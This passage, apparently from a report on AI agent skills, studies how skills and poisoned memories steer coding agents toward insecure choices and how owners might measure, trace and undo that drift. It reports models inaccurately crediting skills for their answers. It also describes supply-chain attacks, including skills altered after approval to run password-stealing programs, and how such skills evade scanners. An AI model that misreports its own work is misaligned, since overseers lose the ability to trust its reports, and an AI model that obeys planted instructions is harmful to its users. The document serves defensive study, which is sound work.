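In the first case, an owner who looked only at the agent with the skill would see a rise from 15% to 19% and might blame the skill, although the new model raised the rate equally with and without it. In the second case, the owner would see no change, even though the new model is safer without the skill and the skill now does more damage than before.

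Detecting the increase from 10 to 13 points would take about 2,800 runs in each of the four conditions, because the uncertainty in all four rates adds up. If the provider has withdrawn the old model and nobody ran it with and without the skill beforehand, the owner can measure the skill's effect on the new model but cannot tell how the update changed that effect.

Skills change too. In Wang and colleagues' sample, at least 40% of skill files had more than one version, and most revisions changed a rule or procedure, so the owner needs to keep the original version of the skill for these comparisons.

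### Why a refreshed baseline hides slow drift

An agent's behaviour may also change for good reasons, such as learning its owner's preferences, and a fixed baseline will then trigger false alarms. One response is to compare each new result with recent ones, but Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found in simulations that such a baseline also adjusts to gradual harmful change. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

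Suppose the rate of insecure choices starts at 5% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week, and the owner compares each week with the average of the previous eight. The current rate is always about 1.1 points above that average, which is less than the allowance of 1.5 in the chart above. This is still true after a year, when the rate has reached 18%.

Paired runs can have the same flaw. If the owner removes the skill only for the test, the agent still has the memory and code that built up while the skill was installed. In the invented example from the start, the difference between the two runs grows by only one point over the months, while total drift grows from 10 points to 17.

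To see the rest, the owner needs a copy of the persistent state from before installation. The owner can then run today's agent, with the skill, on both the old state and the current one. Because the model is the same in both runs, the difference between them shows the accumulated effect. To separate the skill's share from that of ordinary work, the owner would also need a second agent that did comparable work over the same period without the skill.

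No published study appears to have followed an agent with an installed skill through weeks or months of real work and compared its choices with a baseline. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) and *From Registry to Repository* (2026) track changes in skill files, but not in the behaviour of the agents that use them. MemoryDojo's sequences of up to 60 sessions come closer, but they were simulated and began with planted text. The size of the accumulated effect in practice is therefore unknown, and for many skills it could be close to zero.

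A study of whether a skill causes drift in agents generally would need many agents, because even thousands of test runs using one agent's memory and code would only show how that agent behaves. A company with hundreds of similar agents could install the skill on a random half of them and test copies of the agents in both groups every month.

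## Tracing an action back to the instruction that caused it

Suppose an agent writes code that connects to the payroll service without checking its certificate. The agent's context during the session held three skills, a standing instruction file and four memory notes, and the owner wants to know which of them contributed. An item contributed if removing only that item would have made the agent less likely to skip the check.

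Tracing a single action to an instruction can only give a probability that the instruction caused it. In the invented example from the start, a skill raised the rate of insecure choices from 5% to 15%. At most a third of the insecure choices made with the skill would have happened without it, so at least two thirds depended on it. But the rates don't show which choices those were. Replaying the exact situation many times gives a more specific estimate, though it is still a rate.

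### What a log can show

A detailed log records which skills the agent opened, which memories a search returned and what the agent did next. It shows that an instruction was available, but it cannot show what the agent would have done without it, because that run never took place.

Many explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading the log of a finished run and naming what went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that this common method cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. For example, one well-known list of failure types includes verification failures that also appear often in successful runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method found the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the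 time.

The wording of an instruction is weak evidence of whether it caused an action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before it searches for flights and pays. One memory is harmless but unusually worded, and it scores high on relevance to the request and on how much attention the model gives it. Another looks like routine booking advice but contains a payment address that an attacker controls. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the leak, so an owner who went by wording or relevance would have removed the wrong one.

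Relevance is an especially poor way to identify which skill caused a harmful action. Agents load skills because they seem relevant, so harmless and harmful ones will both tend to have high relevance scores.

### Asking the agent which skill it used

The owner could ask the agent which instruction caused the action. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, tested how far such replies can be trusted, using a method called BACKTRACE. After the agent gives its final answer to a problem, the researchers list the available skills in a separate request and ask which ones it used. They also give the same model the same problem without any skill, and count the skill as influential if the two answers differ.

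An agent's claim about whether it used a skill can disagree with the skill's measured influence in two ways. In what Hu and colleagues call silent uptake, the skill changes the answer but the agent does not credit it. In performative use, the agent credits a skill whose removal leaves the answer the same.

They tested twelve models: Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill in three sizes each, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. All twelve attempted 300 true-or-false logic problems about invented categories, and six also attempted 283 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the results when the agent had a valid skill for the task.

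| Model and task | Claimed to use the skill | Answer changed without it | Claim and influence disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, logic | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, logic | 100% | 9% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, logic | 100% | 29% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, logic | 100% | 56% | 44% |
| All twelve models, logic | 97–100% | 1–56% | 44–99% |
| Six models, mathematics | 87–100% | 7–20% | 78–92% |

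The models claimed to have used the skill almost every time, so their claims were little help in identifying when it had affected their answers. Asking them about the skill in the same request as the answer made no real difference.

With an irrelevant skill, some models made the opposite mistake. Qwen2.5-14B never claimed to have used the skill, yet 31% of its logic answers differed from those it gave without one. But its accuracy without a skill was only 57%, close to guessing, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt changes can easily flip answers near that level. They also ran each condition only once and did not estimate how much answers vary between identical runs. Some of the changed answers may therefore have little to do with the skill's advice.

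A model's claim to have used a skill may be true even when the skill did not change its answer, because the model may follow the skill's procedure and reach the answer it would have reached anyway. On 200 easier logic problems, eight models were always right with or without the skill and always claimed to have used it, which may have been true for some of them. The figures show that a claim of use is a poor way to find the skill that changed an answer, but not that the models were lying.

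The researchers also swapped the skills' names and contents. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the logic problems rose from 29% to 81% with the valid skill, and to 79% with the same procedure under another skill's name. With a different procedure under the original name, accuracy was 28%. The model's self-reported use of the skill was 100% in all three conditions. A log that records only a skill's name therefore omits its contents, which are the part that affects behaviour.

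Reading the agent's reasoning was no more reliable. The skill changed the answer in 34% of 3,600 logic runs. A language model that read the skill and the agent's reasoning flagged 76% of the runs as influenced, but the skill had changed the answer in only 31% of those, so picking runs at random would have worked as well. Teams of agents also did badly, because even when they had received no skill, they named one or said where one came from in 59% to 100% of the logic problems, depending on the model.

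Larger models might explain their actions better, and some questions may be easier to answer than others. In the ETH Zurich experiments, for instance, the agents' explanations of their flawed code agreed with the paired comparison.

### Replaying an action with one memory changed

DriftGuard, a method Pan and colleagues propose, tests a memory by changing it and rerunning the agent, rather than by asking about it. It first restores the agent, its tools and its files to their state just before an action. One copy of the agent then continues with its memories unchanged. For the other copy, a language model rewrites a single memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts. Both copies use the same model, settings and random seed, and run until the task ends.

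The method then compares the two continuations and gives four yes-or-no scores.

| Score | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Action change | the next action differs in its tool, its arguments or the way it organises its calls |
| Attack removal | an attack succeeded with the original memory and failed with the rewritten one |
| Violation removal | the agent broke a policy with the original memory and did not with the rewritten one |
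| Task recovery | the task failed with the original memory and succeeded with the rewritten one |

The last three scores count only improvements. If a rewritten memory causes an attack or makes a successful task fail, that does not count against the original. The researchers repeat each comparison three times and keep the majority result for each score.

Replaying everything is too slow while an agent is working. With four memories and three repetitions, every action requires 12 altered continuations as well as the originals. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and use the scores to train a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its input is the request, the history so far, the memory being scored and the other retrieved memories, but not the action the agent is about to take. The model estimates the probability of a "yes" on each of the four scores,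 and the highest probability becomes the memory's risk.

The table shows how many drift-causing memories this model found in three collections of poisoned memories, with the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless ones. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 judged the same memories after seeing a few examples.

| Test collection | Memories that caused drift | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 |
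|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% |

Most flags are still wrong because harmful memories are rare. Of 1,000 memories in MPBench, about 41 cause drift. At this threshold, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of them and 96 harmless ones, so about one flag in five would be correct. The model is therefore more useful for choosing which memories to replay than for identifying which one caused the drift.

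When the researchers removed the agent's history from the model's input, a summary measure of precision on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47 (a perfect score is 1). A memory that is harmless at one point in a task can be harmful at another, which is another reason not to judge it by its text alone.

In use, DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds and about 1,000 tokens per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for the fastest of three other defences. Most of DriftGuard's added time went on rewriting flagged memories. Directly replaying the alternatives took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

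The method suits planted instructions better than gradual drift. Pan and colleagues tested poisoned memories, not installed skills, and kept a comparison only if the rewriting had removed a suspected harmful mechanism. A note that favours short code may contain nothing obvious for the rewriting model to remove. Majority voting also hides small shifts. If a memory raises the rate of skipped checks from 5% to 15%, violation removal can occur in at most 15% of comparisons. Assuming independent repetitions, it would occur in at least two out of three at most about 6% of the time, so the training data would nearly always label the memory harmless on that measure. Measuring such a shift requires the larger samples described earlier.

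### Where to restart the agent

DriftGuard restarts the agent just before an action, which may be too late to measure a skill's full effect. Suppose the agent reads a skill, writes a plan to connect without verification and then writes the code. If the owner removes the skill's text after the agent has written the plan, the agent will probably follow the plan anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that a test measures only a direct effect if it changes the history but leaves the rest of the agent's world as it was. To measure the skill's whole effect on that session, the owner has to restart the agent from a point before the skill loaded.

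If the owner does not know which step went wrong, Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers a way to find it. For each step, the method has the same model decide again in the same context and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. The agent committed to the bad outcome at the latest step where a new decision still changes how often the run ends badly. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The tool call that issues the refund only carries out the decision from the step before, so the owner should test the instructions that were in the context at that earlier step.

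*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose corrections to a step, then re-runs the steps that follow. It counts the step as responsible if any correction makes the task succeed. This is useful for repairs, but it can identify the wrong cause, because a good enough correction late in a run may make the task succeed even when an earlier instruction caused the failure.

All these methods assume that the restored agent behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to rule out variation from the model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

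The saved state had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final grades had been the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. An owner should therefore also replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original. Identical runs of a hosted language model can differ, so the owner may have to compare rates over many replays instead of expecting an exact match.

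### When two skills give the same advice

Removing one item at a time can fail to identify the cause even with perfect replays. Suppose two installed skills each recommend skipping the certificate check, and either one alone raises the rate of skipped checks from 5% to 25%. The table compares this with a case in which the rate rises only if both skills are present. All rates are invented.

| Skills present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
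|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| First only | 25% | 5% |
| Second only | 25% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

When either skill alone is enough to cause the action, removing only one leaves the rate at 25%. The owner might conclude that neither skill matters, although removing both would lower the rate to 5%. When both skills are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 20 points. Adding the two effects would give 40 points, twice the real total.

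Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, encountered this kind of overlap in experiments on poisoned memories, which made agents answer certain questions wrongly or buy a particular brand of toothbrush. Their method removes each retrieved memory in turn, replays the harmful event and records how much the harm falls. It combines this with a second score, which is higher for memories that contradict others on similar subjects.

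Scoring memories by removing them one at a time identified only some of the planted ones. When the researchers deleted the memories with the highest scores, attack success on the questions fell from 50–70%, depending on the model, to 28–34%. When they used both scores, it fell to zero in five of six combinations of task and model and to 10% in the sixth. But once planted memories made up 25% of the store, attacks on the questions still succeeded 40–70% of the time after the audit. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one planted memory does little when others support the same behaviour, and that planted memories that agree with one another no longer stand out as contradictions. For the same reasons, both scores could miss two popular skills that cause the same bad behaviour.

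The thorough solution is to test every combination of items, but the number of combinations doubles with each added item. Ten items have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 49 runs per condition, as calculated earlier, so testing every subset would take 50,176 runs. Testing only the complete set and the ten single removals would take 539.

It takes fewer runs to remove each item from the full set, and also add each item by itself to an agent that has none of them. For ten items, this takes 22 conditions, including the full and empty sets, or 1,078 runs. If either of two skills is enough to cause the behaviour, adding each one alone will reveal its effect, and if both are needed, removing each one will. The test can still miss items in mixed cases. For example, if the behaviour requires a certain memory together with either of two skills, the test will identify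 the memory but neither skill.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total effect among the items. It considers every order in which one could add them, records how much the rate changes when a given item joins, and averages those changes. For item i in a set N of n items,

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a group of items that does not include i, and v(S) is the rate of the behaviour when only that group is present. The fraction containing factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the items in S come before i.

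When either skill is enough, whichever skill comes first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing. Each skill comes first in half the orders, so each is credited with 10 points. When both are needed, the second skill adds the 20 points, and each again gets 10. The credits add up to the true total in both cases, but they don't show whether removing one skill would solve the problem. It would if both are needed, but not if either is enough. An owner who uses Shapley values to find likely causes still has to test removing them.

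An exact calculation needs the rate for all 1,024 subsets of ten items. Shah reduces the work by sampling random orders of the items. The owner would need 22,000 runs for 100 orders, with 20 runs for each of the 11 sets in an order. In the case where either skill is enough, this would estimate each skill's credit to within about 3 points. Shah tested his estimator on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. It gave those steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost none. The three credits added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. He assigned credit to steps, not to skills or memories, and has not reported a test on failures of real agents.

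### Causes that no longer exist as text

The instruction that caused an action may have disappeared before anyone looks for it. If a skill's author has since corrected its example code, replaying the action with the current version may not reproduce the fault, and the owner could wrongly rule out the skill as the cause. The owner needs the exact text that the agent read. For a skill such as wake-up, which fetches new instructions from its author's server, even an old copy of the folder may not contain that text.

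A skill's advice is harder to trace once it has become part of the code. In the certificate example, the agent copied the payroll connection from the billing code in a session where the skill never loaded. Replaying that session with and without the skill would not change the result, but replaying it with a secure version of the billing code would. These replays would show that the billing code was a cause, but not why that code was insecure.

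To find out whether a skill led the agent to write insecure payroll code by way of its earlier billing code, the owner has to replay the session in which the agent wrote the billing code, starting before the skill loaded. Suppose, with invented figures, that the skill raised the chance of insecure billing code from 5% to 60%, and that insecure billing code raised the chance of insecure payroll code from 5% to 40%. If the skill affected the payroll code only through the billing code, it raised the chance of insecure payroll code by 0.55 × 0.35, or about 19 percentage points. Each time the agent copies the insecure practice into new code, the skill's share of the responsibility shrinks, even though the practice stays the same.

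Inherited code can account for a large share of failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier tasks. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to what the agents inherited. These were ordinary programming errors, and the experiment did not involve skills.

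Tracing a cause across sessions also requires the repository, memory, skill version and model as they were at each stage. Version control usually preserves the code, but it may not record which skills and memories were in context when the agent wrote a given line. Without that record, the owner can trace the payroll code only as far as the billing code.

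## Why review before and during use misses gradual drift

Tracing a cause after the fact is slow, so an owner would rather stop a bad skill before it affects anything. The owner can check a skill before installing it and supervise the agent while it works. But most available checks look for malware or single dangerous actions, and drift can happen without either.

### What each kind of check looks for

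The check that takes the least compute is pattern matching, in which a program searches the skill's files for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. It can miss the same request written in ordinary prose. OWASP describes a test in which a pattern-matching scanner caught three of four real malicious skills but missed one that asked the agent in plain language to download and run a program.

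A language model can read a skill's instructions and judge what they would have an agent do, but it may flag far too many harmless skills. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) reports a test on 100 skills, half of them harmless, in which one scanner that relied on a model's judgement flagged almost all of them as malicious.

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, take a third approach, which compares what a skill declares with what it does. They work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose research team Unit 42 has also published a shorter account. Their method uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using passwords. Programs and a language model extract two sets from each skill s. D(s) contains the capabilities that its description and other metadata declare, and A(s) contains those that appear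 in its code and instructions. The mismatches are

U(s) = A(s) \ D(s) and O(s) = D(s) \ A(s)

U(s) is the set of capabilities that the skill uses but does not declare, such as reading passwords in a calculator skill. O(s) is the set of capabilities that it declares but never uses, often because the author started from a template. A language model then reads the skill and this evidence and classifies the skill as malicious or not. If the evidence includes a serious enough risk, such as code that downloads a program and runs it, a fixed rule marks the skill as malicious regardless of the model's classification.

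Wu and colleagues compared this method with the two simpler ones on 906 skills. Of the 404 malicious skills, 44 were real, and the researchers generated the other 360 using published methods.

| Method | Malicious skills found | Real malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 35% | 39% | 18.1% |
| One reading by a language model | 69% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Declared against actual behaviour | 93% | 64% | 2.2% |

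The comparison of declared and actual behaviour did best overall but still missed more than a third of the real malicious skills, a figure based on only 44 cases. The method also never runs the skill, and Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* acknowledges that an attacker who had read about the method could write a description to confuse the model.

The fourth check runs the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox called SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to a working agent and records the files, programs and network connections involved. If the agent tries to read a sensitive file, it receives a labelled marker instead of the secret, so SkillDetonate can track where the data goes. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data reaches an untrusted address, if the agent writes outside approved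 folders after reading the skill, or if the skill brings in a program from an untrusted source.

SkillDetonate detected 95% of the malicious skills in a synthetic benchmark and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It also detected 87% of 622 malicious skills from public registries. Ji and colleagues started with 703 but excluded those whose effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was nothing to observe. Checking a skill takes about two and a half minutes, which is practical before installation.

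Disguised malicious skills have also passed scanners that caught the undisguised versions, as Ji and colleagues found. Drift needs no disguise.

### Why drift can pass all four checks

If someone had written a rule for it, a pattern matcher could find the line in a skill's example code that turns off certificate checks "for development". But no obvious rule would catch a request for short code or an instruction to follow the project's existing style, and either can also lead to missing checks.

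A language model might also detect the disabled check, but it would then have to determine whether the advice was wrong, and disabling the check may be right on a test server. Much of the advice that causes drift is similarly defensible in some settings, which helps explain why six scanners could not distinguish the steered skills in SkillShift from clean ones.

Comparing declared and actual behaviour would probably find no mismatch, because the skill uses the network as declared. The list of capabilities covers which resources a skill reaches, but includes little about how carefully the agent uses them. A preference for one package over another involves no undeclared capability.

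In the sandbox, the agent would write code in the project folder and connect to the billing service. No secret would reach an untrusted address. Nothing in the run would break SkillDetonate's rules, because the user asked for the connection to that service.

A sandbox could be given a rule against unverified connections, but a few runs would still reveal little about a change in frequency. Suppose, as in the invented example from the start, that a skill raises the rate of insecure choices from 5% to 15%. The chance of seeing at least one insecure choice in five runs is

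1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% with the skill, and 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% without it.

A reviewer who sees no insecure choices, or only one, cannot tell whether the skill makes them more likely. As calculated earlier, detecting this shift reliably takes about 141 runs with the skill and as many without. A sandbox session also normally starts with a fresh agent and ends before any memory or code has built up, so at best it tests for the skill's direct effect.

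These checks can still stop some causes of drift. The installer for devinism, which writes reminders into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, would set off SkillDetonate's alarm unless the owner had approved changes to those files. Liu and colleagues report that the sandbox that detected the Dependency Steering skills records the model's actions, network requests and file changes. But if an agent were steered towards a real package such as polars, those records would contain nothing unusual.

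Making scanners stricter increases false alarms, as results on malicious skills already show. Guo and colleagues ran several scanners on the 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills in MalSkillBench. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but found just 21.6% of the malicious ones. The scanner that best balanced detection against false alarms found 86.6% but also flagged 620 harmless skills. Two others did well on attacks carried out by code but found only about a third of the skills that tried to manipulate content through instructions. A scanner strict enough to flag every defensible preference would flag a large share of honest skills, because giving an agent preferences is a large part of a skill's purpose.

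### What the registry surveys count

Surveys of public registries give very different impressions of how many skills are dangerous, mainly because they count different things.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious. To count a skill as malicious, they required evidence of a harmful behaviour, such as stealing passwords or hiding a function from the user, and signs that its author intended it, which excluded skills that were merely careless.

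To reach this number, the researchers first searched for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate three to five times in a sandbox, with a limit of 60 seconds, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers then examined those by hand. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the study ran only 4.4% of its collection. The other 94,093 skills matched no pattern, so the researchers did not observe their behaviour.

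The broader count in *Agent Skills in the Wild* came from the same two registries. Liu, Wang and colleagues searched for 14 risky patterns, and they say their scanner cannot reliably distinguish malice from carelessness. On skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of its warnings were correct and it found 82.5% of the problems.

Wu and colleagues surveyed OpenClaw's registry and published two further counts, one of skills their classifier predicted to be malicious and one of skills with any mismatch between declared and actual behaviour.

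| Survey | Skills examined | What counted | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | confirmed harmful behaviour that appeared intentional | 157 (0.16%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | predicted to be malicious | 4,397 (8.8%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | at least one risky pattern, whatever the motive | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | at least one mismatch with the declared behaviour | 39,933 (80.0%) |

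The 157 cases are a minimum, since the search could only confirm skills that first matched a pattern. The 80.0% figure is better evidence of poor documentation than of danger. Of the mismatches they classified, Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1% to oversight, including some whose intent they could not determine. Their labels came from fixed rules and a language model, and no one checked the intent labels against a human standard.

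The four counts don't measure drift, because none of the surveys compared an agent's choices with and without the skill. A skill with a risky pattern may not affect the code an agent writes, while one that recommends polars in every example could change most package choices and appear in none of the counts. The surveys also give every listed skill equal weight, even though one widely used skill with a slight bias could affect more code than a hundred malicious skills that nobody installs.

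Like Snyk's scan, the gap between 0.16% and 26.1% suggests that a registry would still contain many carelessly written skills after removing every malicious one.

### Text that changes after approval

A reviewer approves the text as it exists on the day of the review. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on a demonstration by the security firm AIR, which published a skill for building landing pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR got the skill into a popular GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, then advertised it on Instagram.

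The skill told agents to follow set-up instructions on an outside website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to steal files.

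AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR had a reason to publicise the danger because it was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills. The weakness exists whatever the figure, because the scanners examined the skill's files, while the instructions that mattered were on a page that could change at any time.

In the skills.sh campaign of July 2026, the attacker changed the skills' own files after the first installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied a family of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed the copies on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. The files still matched the originals on 5 July, when the first installs appeared. On 11 July the attacker added set-up instructions that led agents to run a password-stealing program. Vercel and GitHub removed the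 skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then the family's counters had reached the total mentioned earlier, more than 1.7 million installs. That total combines several skills, so it may count one person many times, and it includes installs made while the skills were still clean. It therefore doesn't measure the number of victims. But the early installs helped the skills look established before they became harmful.

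Both cases involved an identifiable attack, which a second scan might have caught. Someone could also use the same opening to change a skill's advice. For example, a month after a company approved a skill, its author might shorten the example code and drop an input check in the process. The new version would probably pass another scan, for the same reasons it would have passed the first one.

### What pinning solves

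OWASP's list of risks for skills covers such changes under "Update Drift". The June 2026 document is version 0.5; OWASP's project page is labelled 1.0 but describes the launch as still in preparation. The category includes both owners who never update their skills, and so keep known flaws, and owners who accept every update automatically, including a malicious one. OpenClaw can load a changed skill without restarting, so the instructions may change while the agent is working.

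OWASP recommends checking a skill's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character, so the agent's software can refuse to load an altered skill. A version number gives less protection, because an author might replace the files without changing the number. OWASP also advises companies to have a person approve each update and to keep a list of installed skills with their hashes and the dates of their last checks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also ties approval to the hash, so any edit cancels the approval.

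Pinning fixes the skill's own text, but an agent's behaviour depends on much else.

| What changes | Does pinning the skill prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The skill's files on the registry | Yes |
| A web page that the skill tells the agent to read | No |
| A package that the skill installs | Only if the owner pins the package too |
| The model behind the agent | No |
| The agent's memory, standing instruction files and code base | No |

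Pinning would have protected anyone who approved the Paperclip skills before 11 July, as long as the agent used only the approved files. It would not have helped against AIR's demonstration, for the same reason it would not help with the wake-up skill. It also would not stop the disabled certificate check from spreading through the code base, because the hash would still match.

Pinning can also preserve a fault. If the author corrects the example code, a pinned agent keeps using the old version until someone approves the new one, which may take weeks at a company that reviews every update by hand.

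Someone reviewing an update usually sees only what changed since the last version. Ten small edits could each seem reasonable but together turn a neutral guide into one that always recommends the same product. Comparing each new version with the first approved version, as well as the previous one, would make this easier to see. Regularly updating the baseline used to monitor behaviour hides a slow rise in the same way, because each new baseline includes part of the rise.

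### Approving an agent's actions

Once the skill is installed, the user can still supervise the agent. Many agents ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, and the user could reject insecure code at that point.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do, because users accept whole skills without examining what they can do and get tired of frequent permission requests. Even an attentive user sees only one action at a time. Code that connects to a test server without checking its certificate may deserve approval, but the request would not show that the agent now writes such code three times as often as before.

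Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These figures suggest that people check fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Experienced users may still supervise as much overall, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The data also compare people at different levels of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

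The switch to interruptions has both benefits and drawbacks for catching drift. A user who knows the agent well may notice sooner that it has misunderstood a task, but an insecure choice in code that works gives the user little reason to interrupt. If nobody reads the code later, that choice stays in the repository. As noted earlier, more than half of agent-written pull requests in one sample received no explicit review.

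### When standards change

People can also examine an agent's work as carefully as ever but still come to accept more of what they find. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a change in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster.

The cause was the failure of a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas had damaged one of these rings, which the design did not allow for. Engineers investigated, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. Damage appeared again on later flights and was sometimes worse. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous decision, so people came to consider more damage normal.

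Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that its original standard would have ruled out. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures and discussed the damage at formal reviews, but they judged it against a standard that had changed.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay. The programmer Simon Willison took it up in January 2026, predicting a "Challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents. They worry that people give agents broad permissions, nothing bad happens, and they take this as evidence that the practice is safe. The argument is plausible, but it is an analogy, and neither of them measured whether users' standards had changed.

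Anthropic's figures do not settle this either. Let c be the share of insecure changes that a supervisor reads, and r the share of those that the supervisor rejects. The supervisor then stops a share c · r of all insecure changes. Reduced checking lowers c, while a changed standard lowers r. Suppose, with invented figures, that c starts at 80% and r at 50%, so the supervisor initially stops 40% of insecure changes.

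| | Changes read (c) | Rejected when read (r) | Stopped (c · r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| After reduced checking | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| After a change of standard | 80% | 25% | 20% |

The last two rows have the same result, so a fall in rejections cannot show which of the two happened. The rise in automatic approval is evidence about c. Learning about r would require giving supervisors the same set of changes, with known flaws, at the start and again months later, and making sure they read each one. No published study appears to have done this with people who supervise agents.

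Either kind of change would add to the effect of drift. In the invented example from the start, the share of tasks in which the agent made an insecure choice rose from 5% to 22%, a little over fourfold. If the supervisor stopped 40% of these insecure choices at first and 20% later, the share of tasks in which one got through would rise from 3% to 17.6%, almost sixfold.

The remedies also differ. If users were checking less, reading a random sample of the agent's changes in full would help, even if they approved everything else automatically. It would do little if their standard had shifted. In that case, a company could write the standard down as a test that rejects any code with certificate checks turned off, however many earlier examples the repository contains. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and such a rule cannot cover a growing preference for one acceptable package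 over another. To detect that, the company would have to compare how often the agent chooses each package with the original baseline.

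## Removing a skill and undoing what it left behind

Uninstalling a skill ends its direct effect but does not change anything the agent wrote while it was installed. In the invented example given at the start, the rate of insecure choices was still 11% after removal, 6 percentage points above the baseline, because of files outside the skill's folder.

### Where residue can sit

| Place | What reveals the residue | What repair costs |
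|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction files | comparison with an older copy | little, because the files are short |
| Settings and hooks | comparison with an older copy, plus a check of scheduled jobs and login keys | little, once the owner has found every entry |
| Memories | dates and recorded sources | some useful notes |
| Learned skills | the run records behind each version | relearning the skill from clean records |
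| Generated code | a search for the practice, and tests | rewriting and retesting every affected place |
| Other agents | a record of what this agent shared | other owners' time, if they agree to help |

An owner with an old copy of AGENTS.md can see every new line, including reminders like those from devinism's installer. Deciding which lines to keep takes longer, since a colleague may have added some for good reasons.

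Some settings a skill changes are outside the agent. VirusTotal describes a weather skill called evilweather whose installation command also adds its author's key to the computer's list of accepted login keys. If the computer allows remote logins, the author could still log in after the owner deletes both the skill and the agent. A hook can also keep running after the skill is deleted if its program is stored outside the skill's folder.

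Changes that have spread to other agents are the hardest to undo. The wake-up skill contains instructions to recruit other agents, and its server counts them. Changes can also spread innocently, as when colleagues download a repository with a changed AGENTS.md or a learning system sends a revised skill to all its users. The owner can repair their own copy and warn the other owners.

### What survives when a memory is deleted

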